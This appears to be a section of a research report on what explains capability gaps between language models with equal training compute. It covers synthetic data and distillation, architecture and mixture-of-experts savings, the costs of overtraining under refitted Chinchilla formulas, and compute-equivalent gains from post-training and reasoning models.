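Developers who run short of good text can repeat what they already have or use a model to write more, often by paraphrasing their existing documents. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that paraphrasing works better for small models with little data, while repetition works better for larger models with more data. The experiments stopped at medium-sized models, so they don't show which is better for a leading developer.

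Synthetic text may help explain why Microsoft's models look so efficient in Mertens and colleagues' regression, which gave the company a compute factor of 61. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on such text. Liu and colleagues noticed that Phi models and others trained on synthetic data produce unusually many question words, which suggests their training text included many questions and answers. Some of Microsoft's advantage could therefore come from its models' familiarity with the test format.

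The usual compute figure omits the compute used to write and clean training text. *DataOrchestra* (2026) counts the cleaning separately, because modern cleaning methods run one or more language models over the whole raw corpus. Reading a token takes roughly a third as much compute as training on it, so a cleaning model as large as the one being trained adds about a third to the total if it reads every training token once. Rewriting the text takes more. A smaller cleaning model uses less compute per token, but it may have to read far more text than the developer keeps. Two models with the same recorded compute can therefore have taken quite different amounts of compute to produce.

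### Training on a stronger model's answers

The omission matters most when a much more capable model wrote the text. Developers often call training on such text distillation, though strictly that term means copying the stronger model's probabilities for every possible next token. DeepSeek used answers from its reasoning model R1 to train smaller models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that reaching the same scores without R1's answers would have taken several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and multiple orders of magnitude more on MATH.

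The training data contained about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on this data once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 1/5,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. The table shows the results Epoch AI lists for R1 and the Qwen models trained on its answers. AIME is a mathematics competition for school students.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
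|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model's score was 86% of R1's on MATH but less than half of R1's on GPQA Diamond, where guessing earns about 25%. Methods for solving a familiar type of problem seem to transfer to a small model more easily than broad scientific knowledge.

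For broad abilities, Epoch AI expects only several-fold savings and doubts they reach tenfold. The large saving on MATH may not carry over to other skills, and distilled models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. Reasoning across many kinds of task also seems to need large-scale reinforcement learning, which training on another model's answers can't fully replace.

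The evidence for the several-fold estimate is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with six times fewer training tokens. Its developers also used improvements other than distillation, so Epoch AI treats six as an upper bound on distillation's effect. The mini models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, judging by their speed. Reductions in tokens or parameters don't convert exactly into reductions in training compute.

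Two developers with equal skill and compute can produce models that differ in capability if only one has access to a stronger model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from Claude, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used for the Qwen models. If these companies did so, part of their apparent efficiency comes from Anthropic's compute. A developer can limit this by restricting access to its best model.

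Distillation mainly helps developers catch up, so we should still expect a dangerous ability to appear first in one of the largest training runs. After that, other models trained on the first model's answers could reproduce the ability with far less compute, particularly if it is as narrow as competition mathematics.

### Is most software progress data progress?

Researchers often use the term "algorithmic progress" for everything that lets newer models do more with the same compute. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of this progress comes from better data, which makes the term misleading. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, whereas Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics,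 code and questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply expert-written data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, much of it apparently from AI developers.

Millidge admits to presenting little detailed evidence. Qwen3 also had more training text than Llama 2, so the comparison doesn't separate quality from quantity.

Anson Ho discussed this argument in February 2026, in the Epoch AI newsletter essay that put software progress at about tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and Ho doubts that architectural changes alone could explain so much. Ho finds synthetic data and distillation the most convincing part of Millidge's case. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from with about 3% of the training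 compute. But the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the original model, so some of the measured progress comes from undercounting compute.

Ho is not fully persuaded, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Another possible explanation is that a few changes in architecture and training save more compute in larger runs, so methods seem to improve faster than they do as runs grow. But models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily.

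Experiments that measure progress by loss on a fixed body of text can't show how much of the difference in capability comes from training data. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data and not algorithms* points out that better data is especially likely to improve performance on practical tasks, which these experiments don't test.

Millidge proposed testing this more directly by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute, and seeing which change matters more. The 2019-to-2025 comparison did almost exactly this, but measured performance on practical tests instead of loss. Its 12-fold and 3.7-fold gains support Millidge's view of the relative importance of data. But the combined gain of 1.57 times a year is far below most estimates of software progress. On a logarithmic scale, it is about two-fifths of a threefold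 yearly gain and a fifth of a tenfold one.

Data was the larger of the two gains that the researchers could measure, but their experiment doesn't account for most of the software progress that others have estimated. The rest could still come mostly from data, since the experiment left out synthetic text, expert-written examples and answers from stronger models. It could also come from architectural changes that help only in large training runs, from post-training, or from preparing models for the tests.

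## How much comes from architecture and overtraining?

Differences in architecture among leading models are probably equivalent to about a twofold difference in compute, because most developers now use much the same design. The gap between a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, is larger, perhaps sevenfold. A heavily overtrained model can need five times as much compute to reach the same capability, and a very small one can need more. None of these alone could produce the 41-fold gap.

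### Changes to the transformer

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how much compute individual improvements save. The researchers swapped single components of a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer for older ones and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. A newer way of encoding each token's position cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer) cut it by a factor of 1.17. Changing how the learning rate falls during training made less than 5% difference. The largest gain from a change to the network itself, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range.

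Multiplying the gains from four such changes suggests that a modern transformer is 3.4 times as efficient as one from 2017. When the researchers reversed all four at once, efficiency differed by a factor of only 1.33, or 2.7 when they measured it from individual training curves instead of fitted lines. An old component may reduce efficiency more in a design built around its replacement than it did in its original design. Combining separately measured improvements can therefore greatly overstate how far apart two developers are.

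*Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares 2019 with 2025 and finds a 3.7-fold gain from newer recipes, but this gain also includes changes to the optimiser and the starting values. It took six years of published improvements, so developers working at the same time should usually differ by less.

Some changes also matter more than their compute factor suggests. Much research on model design has gone into preventing failures in large runs, such as sudden jumps in the size of parameter updates. A developer without the resulting methods might be unable to finish a very large run.

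### Savings that grow with compute

The transformer itself was a much bigger improvement. It replaced the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what it has read. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. In Gundlach and colleagues' original experiments, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a transformer to match its loss at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶. A later revision of the study raised the 6.3 to 7.9.

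The saving grows because the two designs have different scaling exponents. In the revised fits, the part of the loss above its floor falls in proportion to C^(−0.093) for transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs. Setting the two losses equal gives

LSTM compute / transformer compute ∝ (transformer compute)^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = (transformer compute)^0.39

Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The second section's conversion from scores to compute doesn't account for improvements that grow with compute.

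The original version of the study extended these lines to 2 × 10²³ FLOP and estimated a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM, most of it from the switch to transformers. Epoch AI's newsletter essay on software progress points out that this goes far beyond the evidence, since the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the line had to be extended by a factor of a million. Over that range, small errors in the exponents can change the estimate greatly. In the revised version, the estimated gain at the 2023 level of compute is 3,360-fold, but changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction gives estimates as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold.

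The exact figure matters little for comparing today's leading models, since none of them is an LSTM. But the experiments show that a test on small models can badly underestimate a new architecture. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, adds that such improvements become hard to miss as compute grows, because even a poor implementation beats the old design. Large developers would then tend to adopt the same improvements, so a lasting gap would be more likely between large and small developers than among the large ones.

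The gap between old and new transformers shows little sign of growing in the same way. Their fitted exponents are 0.089 and 0.093. If the small difference between these exponents is real and holds at all scales, the 1.33-fold gain would grow to about threefold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Some layers of a mixture-of-experts model consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have far more parameters without using more compute per token.

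In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group measured the saving by training more than 300 models. They kept the compute per token fixed and increased the number of experts until each token used only 0.8% of them. At every compute level they tested, from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the model that used the smallest share of its experts had the lowest loss. The advantage over dense models also grew with compute.

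From these runs they predicted that a model using about 3% of its experts per token would need less than a seventh of a dense model's compute at 10²² FLOP. To test this, they trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model took about seven times the compute. Their final losses differed by less than 0.01.

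The two models' average benchmark scores were also close, at 45.5 for the mixture of experts and 44.0 for the dense model. But the mixture of experts led by 16 points on HumanEval-Plus, a programming test, and trailed by 12 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The sevenfold saving in compute, measured by loss, therefore doesn't necessarily hold for every ability.

Other estimates vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons and concluded that the gain is at most twofold. Forethought cites a study that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Tian and colleagues attribute the 20-fold figure partly to a sparser design and partly to training settings that the study did not adjust for each compute level.

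Tian and colleagues' formula also implies that the saving grows by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute, and would be around 12-fold at DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3, a mixture of experts, outscored the dense Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute, and architecture alone could in principle explain that result. But the calculation extends the formula to thousands of times the compute of most of the runs it is based on, and V3 is also newer and was trained on different data.

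Counting only FLOP somewhat overstates the advantage of these models. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) likewise found that using a smaller share of the parameters always helped within its tested range when only compute was counted. However, it also considers the time a cluster of 512 chips needs per FLOP, which is lower for less sparse designs. A developer may therefore choose a design that needs more FLOP because it finishes sooner.

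### A 16-fold gap re-examined

Diffusion language models are a more radical change. An ordinary (autoregressive) model writes one token at a time, while a diffusion model starts with hidden tokens and can fill in several at once. This makes it faster to run, but a widely cited 2025 study found that diffusion models needed 16 times as much training compute to predict text equally well.

In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to check that figure. They got a similar result, 17.8-fold, with the older methods, then changed the evaluation and the design in steps.

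| Diffusion model and scoring method | Compute relative to an autoregressive model |
|---|---|
| Original design, original scoring | 17.8 times |
| Original design, exact scoring | 12.8 times |
| Text in blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 times |
| Blocks of 32, separate encoder and decoder | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8, separate encoder and decoder | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4, separate encoder and decoder | 3.0 times |

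The original score was an upper bound on the loss, and it assumed that the model fills in tokens in random order, which it never does in practice. Correcting the score lowered the multiple by more than a quarter without any change to the models. Better designs accounted for the rest of the reduction.

But the smallest gaps come from models that are closer to autoregressive ones. These models write blocks in order, so with blocks of four they fill in at most four tokens at a time. The fall from 7.8 to 3.0 partly reflects this move back toward autoregression, which gives up some of the speed that makes diffusion attractive.

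These figures are for 10²⁰ FLOP. A test of two of the designs at three times that compute found almost exactly the predicted difference in loss. The experiments used only one random seed and one set of learning rates, so they do not establish how the best version of each design would compare. But they show that a published gap between architectures can depend heavily on which versions are compared and how they are scored.

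### What still separates leading models

The nine leading open models with nearly equal compute in the third section are all mixtures of experts, so the sevenfold saving over dense models can't explain their differences. They can still differ in the share of their experts they use. By Tian and colleagues' formula, using 3% instead of 12% reduces the compute needed by about a factor of two at 10²² FLOP.

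Most other design choices seem to matter less. Tian and colleagues found only small effects from mixing in dense layers or changing how much compute goes to attention, the part of the network that brings in information from earlier tokens. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) argues that the router's arrangement does not determine a model's quality.

A new design could widen the gap again. For example, *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) studies models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Extra passes had an effect like adding parameters, up to a limit that was higher for models with more experts. Closed developers may already be using unpublished designs of this kind, or better ones.

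### The best balance of parameters and tokens

Two models with the same architecture and compute can also differ because one developer chose a larger model and the other chose more text. A standard formula for the loss separates the two effects:

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the floor on the loss. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from its limited training text.

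DeepMind researchers fitted this formula in 2022, when they developed Chinchilla. Their constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although they had trained Chinchilla itself on about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the discrepancy to rounded constants and a fitting program that had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and repeated the fit:

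L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

With compute fixed at C = 6 × N × D, making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less text. The size term then falls by about a percent, and the data term rises by b percent. The loss is lowest when the two changes cancel:

a × A / N^a = b × B / D^b

For Chinchilla's compute, this gives 71 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to what DeepMind used. The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters changes little with scale because a and b are nearly equal. It falls from about 22 at 10²¹ FLOP to about 17 at 10²⁵.

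### The cost of overtraining

Suppose a developer keeps the same compute but uses r times the optimal number of tokens per parameter. The parameter count N then shrinks by a factor of √r, and the token count D grows by a factor of √r. As a result, the size term rises by a factor of r^(a/2), and the data term falls by a factor of r^(b/2).

At the optimum, the size term makes up b / (a + b), or 51%, of the loss above the floor, and the data term makes up the other 49%. Overtraining therefore multiplies the loss above the floor by

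F = 0.513 × r^0.174 + 0.487 × r^(−0.183)

For ten times the optimal ratio, F is 0.765 + 0.320, or about 1.085, so the loss above the floor is 8.5% higher.

To express this as compute, we need to know how quickly the loss falls when the balance stays optimal. Combining the two exponents gives a decline in proportion to C^(−0.178), where 0.178 is ab / (a + b). The cost of overtraining is then

compute multiple = F^(1/0.178)

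For r = 10 this is about 1.6, and for r = 100 it is about 5.4. The table compares overtrained models with an optimal model that has the same loss.

| Tokens per parameter, relative to the optimum | Training compute | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 0.24 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 0.18 | 170 |

Developers accept the extra training compute because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Answering takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so the model in the second row uses 60% less compute per token than the optimal model. By this formula, it makes up for its extra training once it has processed about three times as many tokens as the optimal model was trained on.

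Below about 15% of the optimal number of parameters, no amount of text is enough to reach the target, because the size term alone exceeds it.

The compute multipliers do not depend much on whose constants we use. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports a different fit to the Chinchilla data, with exponents of 0.351 and 0.459, which give multipliers of 1.65 and 5.9 instead of 1.6 and 5.4.

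### The opposite mistake

Before Chinchilla, developers tended to make models too large for the amount of text they used. DeepMind's Gopher had only about one training token per parameter. By the refitted formula, an optimal model could have reached the same loss with about half the compute. DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla with nearly equal compute, but the choice of how to balance model size against training text made a twofold difference in how efficiently they used it.

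Much larger errors were possible. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following the 2020 advice of Kaplan and colleagues at 2 × 10²³ FLOP would use nearly ten times as much compute as necessary. However, they used the rounded constants from the original Chinchilla study, which Besiroglu and colleagues found to fit the data poorly. With the refitted constants, the same calculation gives about five times as much.

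### How heavily developers overtrain

Recent models are mostly on the other side of the optimum, some very far from it. The next table uses parameter and token counts from earlier sections. The last column applies the refitted formula and leaves out the two mixtures of experts, because the formula describes dense transformers.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Compute relative to an optimal model |
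|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 19 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | – |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,300 | – |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 | 9 |
| LFM-2.5-1.2B | 1.17 billion | 28 trillion | 24,000 | 37 |

SmolLM3-3B and LFM-2.5-1.2B used the same training compute, but the formula predicts a fourfold difference in how efficiently they used it. The figure for LFM-2.5-1.2B is rough because the model was trained on 28 trillion tokens, more than fifty times as many as the longest runs used to fit the formula (about 500 billion). The formula also assumes fresh text of constant quality, whereas developers may repeat text or save their best text for the end of training.

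The optimal ratio of tokens to active parameters is higher for a mixture of experts than for a dense model, because the inactive parameters let it learn from more text. In Tian and colleagues' fits for one such design, the best model at 10²² FLOP uses 1.8 times as many tokens as the best dense model and a little over half the compute per token, so its optimal ratio is about three times as high. If the same holds for DeepSeek-V3, its 400 tokens per active parameter are about seven times the optimum, and it lost less than a factor of 1.5 to overtraining.

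Closed developers rarely publish these ratios. The 2019-to-2025 comparison puts leading models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla optimum, partly because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate a lot of text during training. If that is right, a developer who cared only about capability could reach the same loss with about a fifth of the compute, using existing methods. A forecast based on heavily overtrained models would not account for this possibility.

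### Whether overtrained models stay predictable

The evidence so far suggests that loss remains predictable when models are overtrained. If it became erratic, overtraining would add to the spread in a way that no formula could correct. Tian and colleagues trained their experimental models on more than three times the optimal number of tokens, to imitate common practice. They assumed that the loss would still follow a power law, citing a 2024 study of overtraining by Gadre and colleagues. Their forecast for 10²² FLOP held for a dense model trained on about 160 tokens per parameter and a mixture of experts trained on about 1,200 per active parameter.

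A model's loss before post-training may not fully predict its capability afterward. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that very long training can make a model more easily damaged by later changes to its parameters. This happened in several pretrained models of different sizes and architectures. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, the effect is worst when the tuning task differs greatly from the original training, and limiting how far tuning can change the model may not prevent it.

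Two base models with the same loss could therefore end up with different abilities after the same tuning. The paper does not establish which optimisers, training texts and objectives make the problem worse, so there is no reliable way to convert this fragility into a compute factor. Developers overtrain many of their most successful models, which suggests careful post-training can usually keep the damage small.

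### Setting these factors against the 41-fold gap

The next table shows how much each factor could explain if it alone produced the stated difference between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. The last column shows what remains of the 41-fold gap after removing that factor, assuming the factor is independent of the others and all differences follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of difference | Gap it could produce alone | Gap that would remain |
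|---|---|---|
| Using 3% or 12% of the experts | 2-fold | 38-fold |
| Old or new recipe for a dense transformer | 3.7-fold | 32-fold |
| Dense model or mixture of experts | 7-fold | 24-fold |
| Optimal ratio or 10 times the optimum | 1.6-fold | 40-fold |
| Optimal ratio or 100 times the optimum | 5.4-fold | 27-fold |

Removing both the sevenfold and the 5.4-fold differences would still leave a gap of about 15-fold. Removing both in full gives a generous estimate of what architecture and overtraining could explain together, because it assumes that developers are widely divided on both choices.

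Architecture probably contributes less to the 41-fold gap than the table allows for. The gap is between models from the same developer, and many of those are adaptations of one base model and so share its architecture. Mertens and colleagues also appear to have counted all the parameters of mixture-of-experts models, which hides most of these models' advantage.

Overtraining can vary much more within one company, because developers often train models of several sizes on the same text. Llama 3.1 405B is close to the optimal ratio, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same 15.6 trillion tokens would have about 1,950 tokens per parameter. By the refitted formula, it would use its compute about a fifth as efficiently as the large model, even though the two shared a developer, data and design.

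## How much comes from post-training?

Post-training can create a larger capability gap between two models with equal training compute than architecture or overtraining usually does. A single technique often improves performance on the tasks it suits as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. When the methods behind reasoning models first appeared, they improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as a 10-fold increase would have. These methods widen the capability gap between models as long as some developers use them better than others, and they seem to improve strong base models more than weak ones.

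### What the compute figures count

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Preference tuning uses people's judgments about which answers are better. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives the model problems whose answers a program can verify, such as math or coding problems, and makes the model more likely to repeat what led to correct answers.

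Other improvements don't change the model's parameters. A user can put worked examples in the request, give the model a calculator or a web browser, or run it many times and pick the best answer. The model can also write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which takes more test-time compute (the arithmetic a trained model does to answer a question).

The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token covers only the main training run, so estimates based on it leave out post-training. The omission hardly matters for instruction tuning, but reinforcement learning can take much more compute because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. Generating takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, and learning takes about six more. A model with 37 billion active parameters that generated and learned from a trillion tokens of attempts would use 3 × 10²³ FLOP,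 or 9% of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. Some published estimates include this compute when the developer discloses it, but none include test-time compute, even when a model's score depends heavily on it.

### The compute-equivalent gain

The term "post-training" came from OpenAI and became widely known when GPT-4 was released in 2023. Later that year, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for improvements of this kind. Take a model trained with compute C, improve it, and measure its new score. Then estimate C′, the training compute that the same kind of model would need to reach that score without the improvement:

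compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

This is the compute factor of the earlier sections, except that it compares a model with an unimproved version of itself.

Davidson and colleagues looked for published results in which an improved small model beat an unimproved large one, and ran no experiments of their own. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Because Toolformer beat a model that took about 20 times as much compute to train, the improvement was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. The table gives a selection of their estimates, many of which are lower bounds for the same reason.

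| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Browsing the web (WebGPT) | over 13 on one question-answering test | 0.01% | 1 |
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| Copies of a model working as an agent (LATS) | over 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80 |
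| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | 1 |
| Instruction and preference tuning (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | 1 |

Most of the surveyed techniques improved performance as much as a more than 5-fold increase in training compute would, and many were above 20-fold, typically for less than 1% of the original training compute. The highest figures are hard to interpret. InstructGPT's gain of over 3,900-fold reflects how badly base models follow instructions at any size, and the same tuning didn't help at all on many other tests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, lists reinforcement learning among the changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency.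 That objection seems right for the extreme cases, because if no realistic amount of pretraining would produce a skill, the multiple of compute describes a model that nobody could build.

The smaller figures are more useful, but the typical gain across all tasks is probably lower still, because inventors tend to publish results on tasks where their technique works. Davidson and colleagues also could not tell how much several techniques would add when combined. In a more recent case, *Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, transformed the industry* reports that tools raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini by a little over 3 points, to 17.7%, on a difficult test covering 100 fields. At the MMLU-Pro slope, that gain is equivalent to only about doubling the compute.

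### Reasoning models

OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. It probably started from GPT-4o or a similar model, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length. In programming contests on the website Codeforces, GPT-4o did better than 11% of human competitors and o1 did better than 62%.

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. The gain was about 9-fold on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and of a similar order of magnitude on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME competition. Across all the model pairs compared,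 estimates ranged from no gain to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10-fold. The reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from.

The gain from reasoning varied between tests even for a single model. With a large reasoning budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a gain four times as high on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning barely helped with guessing where a photograph was taken. It also barely helped with creative writing, possibly because a program can't easily check a story.

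Part of the gain comes from training and part from thinking for longer. Epoch AI separated the two using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. Assuming that this model was its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with reasoning training added, Epoch AI found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would consist of roughly a threefold gain from each. Even without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended reasoning multiplied that by another 10 to 20.

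These estimates depend on guesses about which base model each reasoning model came from. Newer evidence supports some of the guesses. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was also the first author of the 2020 scaling-law study. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. (Claude 3.6 is an informal name for the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the one Epoch AI used in its comparison.)

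GPT-4.5 scores 137 on that index and 137.6 on the ECI, so the two scales seem close. If a point means the same on both, the 7 points between Claude 3.6 and 3.7 correspond to 3 to 10 times the compute, which overlaps with Epoch AI's estimate. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149. At the slopes measured in the Llama families, that 22-point gap would correspond to 40 to 1,400 times the compute. That range is too wide to use as an estimate, but even its lower end is well above the tenfold gain measured for the first reasoning models.

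### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Until GPT-5, each new generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5 (about a sixth as much, by Epoch AI's rough estimates), yet it scores 12 points higher on the ECI.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains this by a change in where extra compute was most useful. Most earlier language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The reasoning methods of late 2024 made it possible to triple post-training compute and gain at least as much as from tripling pretraining. The essay illustrates the saving with round numbers:

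| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning methods, same performance | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The total falls by a factor of nine, and post-training's share rises from 1% to 9%. These numbers illustrate the size of the effect and don't come from OpenAI's accounts.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model takes longer and needs more experiments, and good training tasks take time to design and collect. Competitors were also pressuring OpenAI. In Transformer's news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You suggests that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

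The comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

Radar Digital reports that GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index, so GPT-4.5's pretraining doesn't seem to have failed. This may help explain why GPT-4.5 scored barely higher than a DeepSeek model trained with 115 times less compute, as described in the third section. The extra compute may have produced a better base model, but one that needed stronger post-training to turn that advantage into higher scores.

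### How developers divide their compute in 2026

At first, developers could increase post-training compute very quickly because they were using so little of it. If post-training uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises total compute by only 9%. Once the two are equal, multiplying post-training by ten makes the total 5.5 times as large. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to equality in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected this growth to last little more than a year and GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5.

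In a February 2026 newsletter essay, Epoch AI found too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. Lambert argued in November 2026 that complete post-training at the frontier was becoming too expensive for groups without large budgets, much as pretraining had by early 2023.

Pretraining progress has also sped up again, at least at OpenAI. Pachocki (2026) gave the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and report that since February 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times as fast as from 2022 to 2025. More compute, better text or a better architecture could explain this, so the faster fall doesn't show how OpenAI divides its budget.

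机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less. McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply in the same thread notes that his statement doesn't rule out the largest Claude models having used more.

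Compute figures would still be a flawed guide to capability if they counted post-training properly. Even if a developer now uses as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, including it would only double the total, while post-training can improve capability as much as a tenfold or larger increase in compute would. The improvement also depends on the quality of the training tasks and methods, as well as on the amount of compute.

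### Stronger base models gain more

Pachocki describes techniques for building AI systems as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining. If that is right, the same post-training should do more for a better base model.

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Olmo 3 7B, an open model with saved versions available from throughout pretraining. The benchmark asks the model to write the steps for 7,000 practical tasks, such as making glazed nuts in a slow cooker. A second model checks each answer for any mistake that would prevent the steps from working, and the score is the percentage of answers without one. The second model agreed with the majority of human raters in 80.5% of cases.

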